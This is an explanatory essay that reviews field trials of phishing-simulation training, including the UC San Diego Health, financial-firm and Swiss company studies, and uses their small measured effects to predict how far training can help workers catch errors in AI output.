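# What phishing training trials predict about teaching staff to catch AI errors

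## How phishing simulations train staff, and why they are compared with checking AI

Phishing is fraud in which a criminal poses as a person or organisation the victim trusts, usually by email, and tries to get them to do something unsafe, such as click a link, type a password into a false login page or download a file. The sender may appear to be a bank, a supplier, a colleague or the victim's own personnel department. Email filters stop some of these messages, but the rest reach employees who are busy with something else. For nearly two decades, employers have tried to train staff to notice them. A very common method is to send staff harmless fake phishing emails and teach the people who fall for them.

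Employers now also want staff to catch mistakes by chatbots and other AI systems, which draft letters, summarise documents and answer questions at work. Some of what these systems produce is wrong, invented or unsuitable. An *AI error* is an output of this kind that a worker could in principle catch. The usual remedy is again training. Phishing is the older problem, and researchers have tested training against it on tens of thousands of people at their ordinary jobs. The large trials found small effects. Whether training people to catch AI errors will also have small effects depends on how similar the two tasks are, and judging that requires knowing what phishing training consists of.

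### A simulation from start to finish

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a programme at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Nearly 20,000 employees, including doctors, nurses, and finance and administrative staff, each received a fake phishing email, or *phishing simulation*, about once a month for eight months of 2023. They knew the tests took place but not when.

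Every simulation has a *lure*, a story meant to get the recipient to click. The medical centre used ten different emails. Two reported a problem with the employee's account or password, and three offered a shared work document. Four concerned staff benefits (a new vacation policy, the yearly enrolment period) or workplace rules (the dress code, building evacuation), and one announced a traffic or parking violation. The security team had to set the centre's email system to let the fake emails through, since it might otherwise have quarantined them. A simulation therefore tests how staff respond to emails that the filter might have stopped.

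Suppose the month's simulated phishing email is about a change to the vacation policy, and a nurse clicks the link to read the new rules. In a real attack, the link might lead to a false login page or start a malicious download. Here it opens a web page with a notice that the email was a simulation and some advice on recognising the next one. The centre tried several versions of that page: a fixed set of tips, a question-and-answer exercise, and adaptations of both based on the email the employee had just clicked. The material ended with a button to acknowledge it, but employees could leave the page before reaching it.

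Staff who do not click get no lesson that month. They count as successes whether they recognised the fake email or were too busy to open it. The *failure rate* is the share of recipients who click or, in some programmes, who go on to enter a password.

The next month, the nurse receives a different lure. Each simulation after the first tests what the previous lesson taught her and provides an opportunity for another. But some lures are far more tempting than others, so a fall in the failure rate may only mean that this month's lure was less tempting. To account for this, researchers use a *control group* of employees who receive the same emails but no training. At UC San Diego Health, employees in that group who clicked saw an ordinary "page not found" error.

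### Annual courses, embedded training and the teachable moment

The lesson that follows a click is called *embedded training* because it is part of the working day. Most large employers that use it also run a separate annual course. At UC San Diego Health, the personnel system assigned each new employee a security course to finish within a few weeks, and assigned it again a year after completion. The course, from the training company KnowBe4, used videos and quizzes to cover a range of threats, including phishing. Everybody has to take the annual course, while embedded training reaches only the people who fail a simulation. It appears at a moment they did not choose, and they can close it immediately.

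The case for embedded training comes from learning science and from frustration that people don't read training materials. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory wrote on a slide that people can learn from online materials, "if only we could get them to read them". According to a post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, who worked on the method there, compared security education to nailing jelly to a wall. He argued that people are hard to motivate because security is a secondary task for them, and that lessons may also lead them to suspect genuine messages.

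His group built PhishGuru, a system that sent people training emails disguised as attacks and showed anyone who fell for one a short explanation of the cues they had missed. The employee practices by making a real decision about a message in her own inbox, whereas a quiz question about phishing reveals that phishing is the subject. She gets feedback immediately, while she can still see what misled her. She also has a new motive to learn, because she now knows that she can be fooled. Kumaraguru calls this the *teachable moment*.

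The theory is plausible, but people may be least able to learn at the moment they make a mistake. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often fall for phishing because they are overloaded or short of time, and that attackers create urgency on purpose. A nurse who clicked because she had only ninety seconds between patients is still just as rushed when the training page opens.

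Lain and colleagues also observe that a simulation does more than teach. A failed test reminds an employee that phishing exists, and it may make her worry about failing again. Some employers cut off internet access until the employee completes training, and in the harshest cases staff can risk their jobs. (UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their employment.) Even without a stated policy, staff may fear repercussions from management. An improvement after training could therefore come from knowledge, which is the main concern of the theory of the teachable moment, or from the reminder or fear. The failure rate alone cannot separate these causes.

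### Why employers run these programmes

Organisations train staff to spot phishing partly because the threat is large. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study that ranked phishing as the largest source of successful breaches, at 16%. In the same year, the US Department of Health and Human Services reported more than 725 large healthcare data breaches, involving over 133 million health records. Filters have improved over 20 years but still miss some phishing emails, so employees have to catch the rest.

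The other reasons for training staff come from outside the organisation. The department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations hold awareness training every year and send out simulated phishing every month. According to Ho and colleagues, organisations in general train staff partly to satisfy regulations or insurance guidelines, and UC San Diego Health ran its programme partly to comply with external requirements. A multi-billion-dollar industry sells ready-made simulations and teaching pages.

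These pressures reward having a programme, because a regulator or an insurer can easily confirm that a course exists, that staff completed it and that simulations went out on schedule. It is much harder to establish whether those staff would spot a real attack. Lain and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that organisations use simulations mostly to get a simple metric and much less to educate staff properly. The popularity of phishing training is therefore weak evidence that it works, and the same is true of any training that employers adopt under similar pressure.

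### The same remedy for AI errors

AI is now common enough in ordinary jobs that checking its work is a routine task. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of workplace use. Daily use was much higher in technology (44%) and finance (29%) than in most industries. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) finds that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. The drop in searching may matter because people also discover wrong answers by looking things up.

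*Overreliance* means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the word refers to an action, which distinguishes it from trust, a state of mind. A clerk who distrusts a chatbot may still paste its answer into a letter because the letter is due at five, and if the answer is wrong, she has overrelied on it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one of the mental habits that lead to overreliance. Haste or a heavy workload can also lead to it.

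Chatbots make the habit easy to fall into. The large language models behind them can present an invented fact as fluently and confidently as a true one, so the wording gives little warning. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that did not exist. Those lawyers had the training to look the cases up, and people with less expertise or time are less able to check a chatbot's answers.

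Some employers have responded with courses. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. About a third of the workers who used AI at least monthly said their employer had given them formal training. Of those with training, 83% said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of the other users. This doesn't show that trained workers catch more errors, because a worker would save the most time by accepting everything the AI produces.

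European Union law covers such training. Article 4 of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, has applied since February 2025 to organisations that supply AI systems ("providers") or use them at work ("deployers"). It originally required them to ensure their staff's "AI literacy", roughly the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July 2026, softened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators reasoned that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

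The duty is still broad, covering ordinary chatbot use in any sector and in organisations of any size, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The law does not require a set course or a certificate. The regulator advises organisations to document their measures to prove compliance, and to evaluate from time to time whether those measures met their objectives. On this reading, an online course with a completion log would probably go a long way towards satisfying Article 4, whether or not it made anyone better at catching wrong answers. Annual security courses are in much the same position.

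Article 14 of the same Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and AI in some regulated products. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. The overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that mention. For biometric identification, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 does not apply yet. The July amendment set its start at 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August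 2028 for the regulated products.

### What the two tasks have in common

A payroll clerk at the same medical centre could make similar mistakes with an email and an AI summary. On Monday she gets an email about a change to the vacation policy and clicks the link, which is fake. On Tuesday she asks a chatbot to summarise the new policy for a colleague and forwards the summary, which includes a deadline that isn't in the policy. She trusts both because most such emails are genuine and most such summaries are right.

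She was busy with payroll both times. Most of what came across her screen was trustworthy, and the occasional bad item looked much like the good ones. Checking everything would have taken a lot of time, and nearly every check would have found nothing wrong. A course on phishing or chatbot errors removes most of these conditions, because she knows she is there to look for fakes or errors and has time set aside to do it. Her performance in the course may therefore be a poor predictor of what she will do during a normal workday.

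The most relevant workers for this comparison are people like the clerk, who have no specialist knowledge of AI and often no deep knowledge of the output's subject. The clerk, for example, is not an employment lawyer. A software engineer reviewing AI-written code or a radiologist reading a scan alongside an AI system can draw on their own expertise, so findings about them should be applied to the clerk with caution. She is more like the ordinary email user, who is not a security specialist but is still asked by an employer to judge suspicious messages. The two tasks differ, notably because a phishing email has an author who means to deceive and an AI error usually doesn't, but they are similar enough to base a first prediction on the phishing trials.

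## How much phishing training reduces clicks

Using phishing training to predict how well staff can be taught to catch AI errors requires a figure for how well phishing training works, and the published figures differ. Some employers have seen failure rates halve over a year of simulations, while the largest randomised trials found small effects or none. Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, call the effectiveness of this training "a hotly-debated topic". Much of the disagreement arises because some studies had no control group and some measured what people knew rather than what they did at work.

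### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The programme at UC San Diego Health was also a randomised experiment, and it gives the best single estimate. After removing inactive accounts and temporary staff, Ho and colleagues had data on 19,789 full-time employees. The medical centre had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people for all eight monthly simulations. Four groups each got a different version of the training page when they clicked, and the control group got the error page.

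Employees within each group were also randomly assigned to one of four "tracks", which determined which lures they received and in what order. Each month, everyone on the same track got the same email, whether they were in a training group or the control group. The lure therefore can't explain a difference between groups on the same track.

The lures themselves differed enormously. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on the email about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on the one about vacation policy. Even two emails on the same theme could be far apart: the other message about staff benefits, on the yearly enrolment period, caught 7.6%. The table compares the control group with the average of the four training groups on each lure, using the rates that Ho and colleagues report. (The differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.)

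| Lure | Control group | Training groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.6% | 1.9% | +0.3 |
| Login account problem | 3.4% | 1.1% | −2.3 |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% | −2.2 |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% | −2.8 |
| OneDrive medical document | 9.9% | 9.1% | −0.8 |
| DocuSign document | 11.1% | 10.0% | −1.1 |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% | −3.0 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% | −2.1 |
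| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% | −2.9 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% | −0.3 |

Trained staff did better on nine of the ten lures, but never by much more than three percentage points. Training made almost no difference on the most tempting lure. The average gap between trained and untrained staff was 1.7 percentage points. No version of the training page was consistently the best.

Imbalances between the groups could still affect these averages, so Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the lure, the month, the track and each person's earlier failures. They excluded the first month, when nobody had yet seen a lesson. The model gave an *odds ratio* of 0.905, meaning that the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the training groups. Odds are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, so an employee with a 20% chance of failing has odds of 0.25.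 The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.863 to 0.950. This range excludes 1, the ratio that would mean no effect, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The 9.5% reduction and the 1.7-point reduction describe the same result, although the first sounds larger. If the hospital sent 10,000 simulated phishing emails, a thousand with each lure, 1,376 would get a click at the control group's rates and 1,204 at the training groups' rates. The difference is 172 clicks, which is 1.7 for every hundred emails sent and about an eighth of the clicks expected without training. The model's figure is nearer a tenth because the model weights the data differently and adjusts for more things. A company selling the training could therefore truthfully say that it cuts failures by roughly a tenth, while a sceptic could truthfully say that it makes no difference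 to 98 emails out of a hundred.

The relative reduction is more useful for applying the result to another workplace, because the starting failure rate varies so much. Sommestad and Karlzén, in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, found an average failure rate of 21% across 48 papers. If training lowered the odds by the same 9.5% there, the rate would fall by about 1.6 percentage points. With a lure that fools only 2% of people, it would fall by about 0.2 points. The absolute reduction is better for deciding whether the training is worth the money, since the employer wants fewer clicks. Switching from the Outlook email to the vacation email raised the failure rate by 29 points, about 17 times as much as training lowered it.

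The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the end of the eighth. By then, about a quarter had failed two or more simulations and 3.5% had failed at least four. Hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the last one. Passing a test in a given month is therefore weak evidence that someone can recognise phishing, because they may just not have received a lure that would fool them yet.

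The 1.7 points are the average effect of the programme on everyone in the training groups, including people who never saw a lesson. Only people who clicked saw one. When the second email went out, around nine in ten members of the training groups had never seen a training page, and more than four in ten never saw one during the whole trial. The effect on those who did was probably larger. But the average is more relevant to an employer deciding whether to buy embedded training, because the programme doesn't reach most staff in most months.

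The trial was also limited to one medical centre, and it counted clicks, although some people who clicked might have stopped before typing in a password. The error page may also have made a few people in the control group suspicious, which would make training look slightly less effective than it was. The measured effect was small, and these limits seem unlikely to have hidden a large one.

### Training everyone before the test

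If embedded training does little because it reaches so few people, training everyone in advance should work better. Rozema and Davis (2025) tested this in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, with 12,511 employees of a US-based financial technology firm who completed the trial between December 2024 and April 2025. The company assigned 6,023 of them to watch lecture videos and then take a quiz. Another 6,026 watched the same videos and then did interactive exercises in which they picked out the suspicious parts of sample emails. The control group of 462 had no training until the study ended. Within three months of the course, each person received one simulated phishing email, chosen at random from nineteen.

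Training had no detectable benefit. The failure rate was 9.8% in the control group, 10.6% after the lectures and 10.4% after the lectures and exercises. The email was reported by 9.7% of trained staff and 8.9% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The difficulty of the email mattered more. Rozema and Davis measured it with the *NIST Phish Scale*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops technical standards. NIST recommends considering the human context when interpreting click rates, because a rate means little unless one knows how hard the email was to spot. The scale combines two ratings:

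- *Cues* are visible signs that an email is fake, such as a spelling mistake, a strange web address or broken formatting. The fewer there are, the harder the email is to detect.
- *Premise alignment* is how well the story fits the recipient's work. A query about an unpaid invoice fits someone in accounts at the end of the month very well, and a warehouse worker hardly at all.

Emails count as easy if they have many cues and an implausible story, and hard if they have few cues and a story that fits the recipient's job. At the financial firm, 7.0% of recipients clicked on the easy emails, 8.7% on the medium ones and 15.0% on the hard ones. The hospital's ten lures support much the same conclusion, but the firm's results are better evidence because someone rated the emails before looking at who clicked.

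Members of the firm's own security team rated the lures, and their ratings were not entirely consistent. In the published list, a notice about an undelivered Gmail message and one about a restricted mobile device have identical scores, including 16 cues each and the highest rating for premise alignment, but the first is classed as easy and the second as medium. The results are good evidence that some lures are about twice as effective as others, but weaker evidence that a typical security team could reliably use the scale to tell which ones.

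### Does the training "not work"?

The title of Rozema and Davis's paper claims more than their data can support, because the control group had only 462 people. About 10% of them failed, so the figure for untrained staff depends on about 45 failures, and a handful more or fewer would have changed it noticeably.

The uncertainty is easy to calculate. The standard error of a difference between two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, is

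√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

At the financial firm, 10.5% of the 12,049 trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8% of the 462 people in the control group. The standard error of this 0.7-point difference is 1.4 points, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.8 points, in each direction. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a benefit of about 2.1 points to a harm of about 3.5. That range includes the average improvement of 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health, so the firm's result doesn't contradict the hospital's. A result like the firm's would be common if training had the same small effect in both places.

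The study would have needed about 3,000 people in the control group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 1.7-point improvement. To comply with regulations, the company required most employees to take their annual training on time, which left too few people in the control group to test reliably whether the training works.

The trial rules out a large benefit from the courses. Halving the failure rate would have lowered it by nearly five points, and even 462 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Adding the exercises to the lectures changed the failure rate by 0.2 points, give or take about 1.1. That estimate is fairly precise because both groups were large.

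In Rozema and Davis's paper, the effect of training seemed to depend on the difficulty of the email, with a *p*-value of 0.014. (A *p*-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if difficulty made no difference to the effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant.) Rozema and Davis nevertheless describe the interaction as not significant. In their model, training compared more favourably on hard emails than on easy ones, by more than nine points. If that difference is real, an overall average would hide the cases where training matters most. But if the company spread the emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard one, and the hospital saw hardly any benefit on its most tempting lure. I would want a larger trial to repeat the result before relying on it.

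### Falling failure rates without a control group

The most favourable figures come from employers who tracked their failure rate over time. In *Spotlight on Phishing*, Quinkert, Degeling and Holz analysed 429,418 simulated phishing emails that a consulting company sent to the staff of 77 client firms between November 2018 and April 2020. Staff clicked on 19.1% of the emails in an opening phase of a few weeks and 10.6% in the longer phase that followed. The researchers conclude that sustained training helps people identify phishing.

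Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a similar fall at 20 European companies under one owner. More than 1,300 employees received up to ten simulations each during 2024, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

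Neither study had an untrained group, so their results don't show how failure rates would have changed without training. In the untrained control group at UC San Diego Health, the failure rate would have dropped from 31.0% to 1.6% if the hospital had sent the vacation email first and the Outlook email last. Results varied just as widely between lures in the other two studies. Click rates on the consulting company's emails ranged from 3% to 34% depending on the combination of persuasion techniques. At the European companies, a fake notification from the project-tracking tool Jira fooled 36% of recipients, while a fake DHL delivery notice fooled none.

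The people tested also change over time, as do the emails. Only 14 of the consulting company's 77 clients had finished the second phase, and eight large clients accounted for about half of all the emails. When Quinkert and colleagues gave every client equal weight, the fall shrank from 8.5 points to 5.3. Sixty-one clients improved, but easier emails in the second phase could have produced the same pattern. The European companies had their lowest failure rate, 2.8%, in August, when many staff were on holiday. New employees there caused about a quarter of the failures at times when they made up less than a tenth of the workforce, perhaps because they had missed the training or did not yet know what their company's real emails looked like.

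Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, which they take as a sign that the immediate feedback worked. This is not evidence of learning, because most people who fail a rare test once will not fail it again, with or without feedback. Overall, 5.1% of the study's emails led to a failure. If each employee received ten emails, each with an independent 5.1% chance of fooling them, about 41% of employees would fail at least once, and 78% of those would fail exactly once, without any training.

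Siadati and colleagues used statistics to try to make up for a missing control group. They had eight months of results from a company of 19,000 employees, who received random selections from 26 lures. According to Ho and colleagues, Siadati's regression model suggested that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails. Because the lures were random, the model could adjust for differences in difficulty fairly well. The effect of training was harder to isolate because the training went to the people who clicked.

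*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the estimated effect of training depends on the method used. The study covered 17 phishing simulations and 19,341 staff at a large university. People who clicked on one email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked. Taken at face value, these figures mean the lesson doubled the risk. A standard method that compares each employee only with their own record gives the opposite result, that clicking and seeing the lesson made them less likely to click next time. The researchers reject that estimate because the method is known to give wrong results when there are only about ten observations per person.

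Their preferred models suggest that most of the gap reflects lasting differences between people. Some staff have busier jobs or less technical knowledge, and they click more often both before and after a lesson. The remaining increase is between 1.4 and 7.1 points, but everyone who clicked also saw the training page, so the data cannot separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click. A control group that clicks but gets no lesson makes it possible to separate them.

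Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale*, ran three simulations at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. Failure rates fell over time, and they conclude that training before simulations can improve awareness. But as Ho and colleagues point out, the experiment had no true control group, so the fall could have come from weaker lures in the later simulations. The experiment did vary the timing of the training, which made no significant difference.

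### Volunteers, quizzes and working staff

Much of the early confidence in phishing training came from laboratory studies. Volunteers played an office worker and sorted genuine emails from fake ones, then received some training and sorted again, generally with better results. These studies often had proper comparison groups, so easier fake emails in the second round cannot explain the improvement.

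However, the volunteers had agreed to spend time on the subject. In one experiment they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas most hospital staff left the training page within seconds. The volunteers also knew that their task was to judge emails, as people on a course do. Training may well improve what people can do when they are paying attention but change little about what they do during ordinary work.

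The most recent published meta-analysis, *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024), found effects in the same direction. It pooled the results of 69 studies of all kinds of security training, including phishing training. It reports effects as *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

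| Outcome | Pooled effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and similar | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

Training had a large effect on what people knew and thought, and a much smaller and less certain effect on what they did. Prümmer and colleagues see a "clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". Like Rozema and Davis's title, that goes too far, because the interval includes a large benefit as well as zero. Some of the 33 studies that measured behaviour also relied on what participants said about themselves, according to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. No training method did significantly better than the others. An older meta-analysis, *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, covered 19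 studies of ways to protect people against manipulation, with 23,146 participants, and found that the effects differed substantially between interventions.

Multiplying the natural logarithm of the hospital trial's odds ratio (0.905) by √3/π gives an approximate *d*, the scale used in the meta-analysis. The benefit is about 0.06, which is a sixth of the pooled effect on behaviour and less than a fifteenth of the effect on knowledge. The meta-analysis could not include the trial because the search for studies ended in August 2023. Adding a trial of nearly 20,000 employees would probably lower the estimate for behaviour.

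Training improves knowledge more easily than behaviour, so a quiz at the end of a course on AI errors could overstate how much better staff have become at catching them. Counting the mistakes that staff miss before and after the course is better, but the count will also fall if the AI system improves in the meantime or if the later mistakes are easier to see. Only a comparison with untrained colleagues who handle the same outputs rules out these other explanations.

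Few randomised trials have tested phishing training on working staff. Caputo and colleagues ran three rounds of simulations with 1,359 employees and found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff, though a trial of that size could easily miss an effect as small as the hospital's. In a larger trial by Lain's group, trained employees did somewhat worse than untrained ones. Given these trials, about a tenth is a reasonable estimate of how much a programme like the hospital's reduces clicks, though it may be too high. If checking AI output worked the same way, a payroll department that used to miss 100 chatbot errors would still miss about 90 after the training.

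## Which part of the training works, and how long it lasts

The hospital's programme lowered clicks by about a tenth, but that figure doesn't show whether the lesson, the reminder that phishing exists or the fear of failing again was responsible. An employer who wants staff to catch AI errors needs to know which of these matters, because a course takes hours of everyone's time, while a reminder takes a few seconds.

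### Separating the lesson from the reminder and the threat

Lain and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each part of the training separately at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees, in jobs ranging from logistics and shop work to accounting and management. The company picked 4,554 of them at random. Between August and October 2021, it sent each of them three simulated phishing emails over six weeks, in random order. The links led to a fake login page, and employees failed the test if they submitted a password there. The researchers counted clicks separately because people sometimes open a page just to inspect it.

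The company randomly divided these employees into nine groups of about 500. After a failure, three groups saw a training page immediately, three got an email the next morning with a link to the same page, and three got no training. Of the three groups in each condition, one could also receive a warning, one was promised a reward, and one had neither.

The warning was an email that arrived the morning after an employee failed a simulation. It told her that she had failed and that another failure would mean a compulsory course, but it gave no advice on how to spot phishing. Her manager received it too. Staff in the control group never learned that they had failed.

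The table covers people who failed at least one test. The company treated the groups without rewards alike until the first failure, so the people from those groups are comparable. The share who failed at least twice is calculated from the percentages that Lain and colleagues report.

| What followed a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed at least twice | Failed all three tests | Clicked all three links |
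|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 31.5% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| Training page immediately | 151 | 21.9% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| Training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Warning email | 136 | 15.4% | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| Immediate training and warning | 143 | 14.0% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Next-day training and warning | 135 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

People who got only the warning clicked significantly less often than people who got only the immediate training page, though the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they submitted a password. Adding the training page to the warning made little difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training helps because it reminds people of the threat, not because of its content.

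However, the groups are small. The 7.9% of the control group who failed all three tests were ten people, compared with one in the training page group and two in the warning group. The share who failed at least twice is a little more reliable. The warning lowered that share by 16 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 26. The immediate training page lowered it by just under 10 points, with an interval from a rise of about one point to a fall of 20. The warning could therefore be much better than the training page or slightly worse. The last row of the table gives an idea of how much luck affects these figures, since staff who got both next-day training and a warning failed more often than staff who got either alone.

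Lain and colleagues write that they left out people who failed only their last test and so had no chance to improve. But their counts match the number of people who failed at least once. If the figures do include people who failed only their last test, those people dilute the differences between the groups, and the true effects are probably somewhat larger.

The trial provides fairly good evidence that staff can improve without a lesson. It doesn't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the threat, because the warning contained both, and Lain and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a reminder alone. The next-day training comes closest to such a test, because its email made no threat. The training did about as well as the warning, but supervisors had to make sure staff completed it within a week. The warning also taught people something, since an employee who hears that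 yesterday's message about renewing her building badge was fake learns what one fake looks like.

The control group's history also suggests that the reminder matters. Their company trained new staff on phishing, repeated the training every year and regularly sent simulations with a training page, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten all of it in six weeks. The main difference was that nobody told them about their mistakes, and they still did worse than their colleagues.

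### Attention or knowledge

After the trial, the researchers interviewed 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two of the three tests. Most remembered the training page, but almost none had read it. Some had no time, and others closed the page as soon as they realised the email was a test, thinking there was nothing more to know. The few who did read it found nothing new. One person who had fallen for all three emails said the page listed "all the rules you know". Another blamed the volume of email, saying "You just click: Next, next, next". The employees valued the occasional jolt that made them careful again.

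Lain and colleagues therefore see the main problem as a lack of attention, not a lack of knowledge. The interviews support this reading but can't prove it. The company invited about 200 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who have just failed a test may also rather say they were busy than admit they didn't know the rules. These employees could explain phishing and its usual signs well, but the company had been training its staff for years. Staff who have never been trained might lack knowledge as well as attention.

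The trial's other results fit the same interpretation, some better than others. Staff trained a day after their mistake had fewer repeat failures than those trained immediately, although the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the theory of the teachable moment, at least in its simple form, which holds that people learn best at the moment of their mistake.

Rewards made no detectable difference. The company promised 1,443 employees a small gift, which turned out to be a box of chocolates, for correctly reporting a phishing email. These employees did not report more emails than the control group and were no better at avoiding simulated phishing emails. Few of the people interviewed had noticed the offer, and several disliked being rewarded for something they saw as part of their job. A larger prize might work better.

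The evidence on compulsory training is much weaker. Staff in the warning groups had to complete a course after their second failure, and Lain and colleagues report that this did not significantly reduce further failures. But only 21 people in the group with the warning alone failed twice or more, which is too few to support a conclusion about compulsory courses. Two of those 21 failed the third test, compared with ten out of 40 in the control group and one out of 33 in the group with the voluntary training page.

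Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study by Gordon and colleagues of staff who had failed five or more phishing simulations in about two years. Their employer made them take an intensive course, but over the next five simulations they continued to fail more often than everyone else. The course may still have helped, because they might have failed even more often without it.

### How much of the lesson staff take in

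The behavior of staff at UC San Diego Health matches what the Swiss employees said about their training page. Over the eight months, employees in the four training groups failed 15,332 simulations, and each failure opened a lesson. More than half of these sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the version of the page, between 37% and 51% had a recorded time of zero, though some of these may be errors, because the page could not time people whose browsers blocked its script. Only 5.5% of sessions lasted more than a minute and a half.

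Staff reached the end of the lesson and clicked the button to acknowledge it in 24% of sessions. They completed 33% of sessions with the general list of tips and 16% with the general question-and-answer exercise, which required an answer to every question. Completion was 23% for first sessions and 24% for later ones, so growing tired of the lessons does not alone explain the low rate. Ho and colleagues think a more likely reason is that people treat security as a secondary task and want to get back to their work.

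These figures help explain why the programme had a small effect and why all four versions did about equally well. The wording of a lesson can't matter much to someone who closes it immediately. The lesson might still work if people finished it. Among staff given the interactive exercise, those who had completed it at least once had 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than those who had not (odds ratio 0.809, 95% interval 0.730 to 0.896).

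Staff decided for themselves whether to finish the training. A nurse who answers every question on a training page is probably less rushed or more conscientious than her colleagues, and would have been more careful with the next email anyway. This *self-selection* can make a lesson look effective even if nobody learns anything from it.

Ho and colleagues offer an argument against this possibility. Conscientious people should also be more likely to finish the fixed tips, so if self-selection explained everything, those who finished the tips should have done better later too. However, they were no less likely to fail (odds ratio 1.059, interval 0.978 to 1.146). The argument has some force, but the two kinds of lesson may select different people. Anyone can finish a page of tips by scrolling down and clicking a button, whereas the exercise takes time and effort, so completing it is a stronger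 sign of a careful employee. Ho and colleagues leave the question open.

Random assignment avoids the problem, and the hospital did randomly assign staff to the different kinds of page. Averaged over the ten lures, the failure rate was 12.1% in the two groups with fixed tips and 12.0% in the two groups with interactive exercises. But so few people finished an exercise that even a real 19% benefit for them would have lowered the average by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

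Rozema and Davis's trial at the financial firm is a better test, because everyone in it had completed the training. If interactive exercises lowered the odds of failing by 19%, adding them to the lectures should have cut the failure rate by about 1.8 percentage points. It fell by only 0.2, give or take about 1.1. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the apparent benefit at the hospital. But the results may also differ because the firm's staff did their exercises in a course rather than right after a mistake.

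### How quickly the benefit fades

Early research on embedded training suggested that its effect could last at least a month. *Results from "Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft"* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) describes a trial of PhishGuru with 515 students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University. On the first day, 52.3% of the 172 people in the control group clicked on a simulated phishing email, as did 48.4% of the 343 people in the training groups. Four weeks later, the figures were 44.2% and 24.5%, so the gap had grown from about 4 points to almost 20.

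That effect is far larger than the hospital's, but the participants had volunteered for a study whose name showed it was about identity theft. The training groups also included people who had a second lesson on day 14, so the 24.5% does not measure only what people remembered after 28 days. Cranor and two other academics at the university had founded a company to sell PhishGuru.

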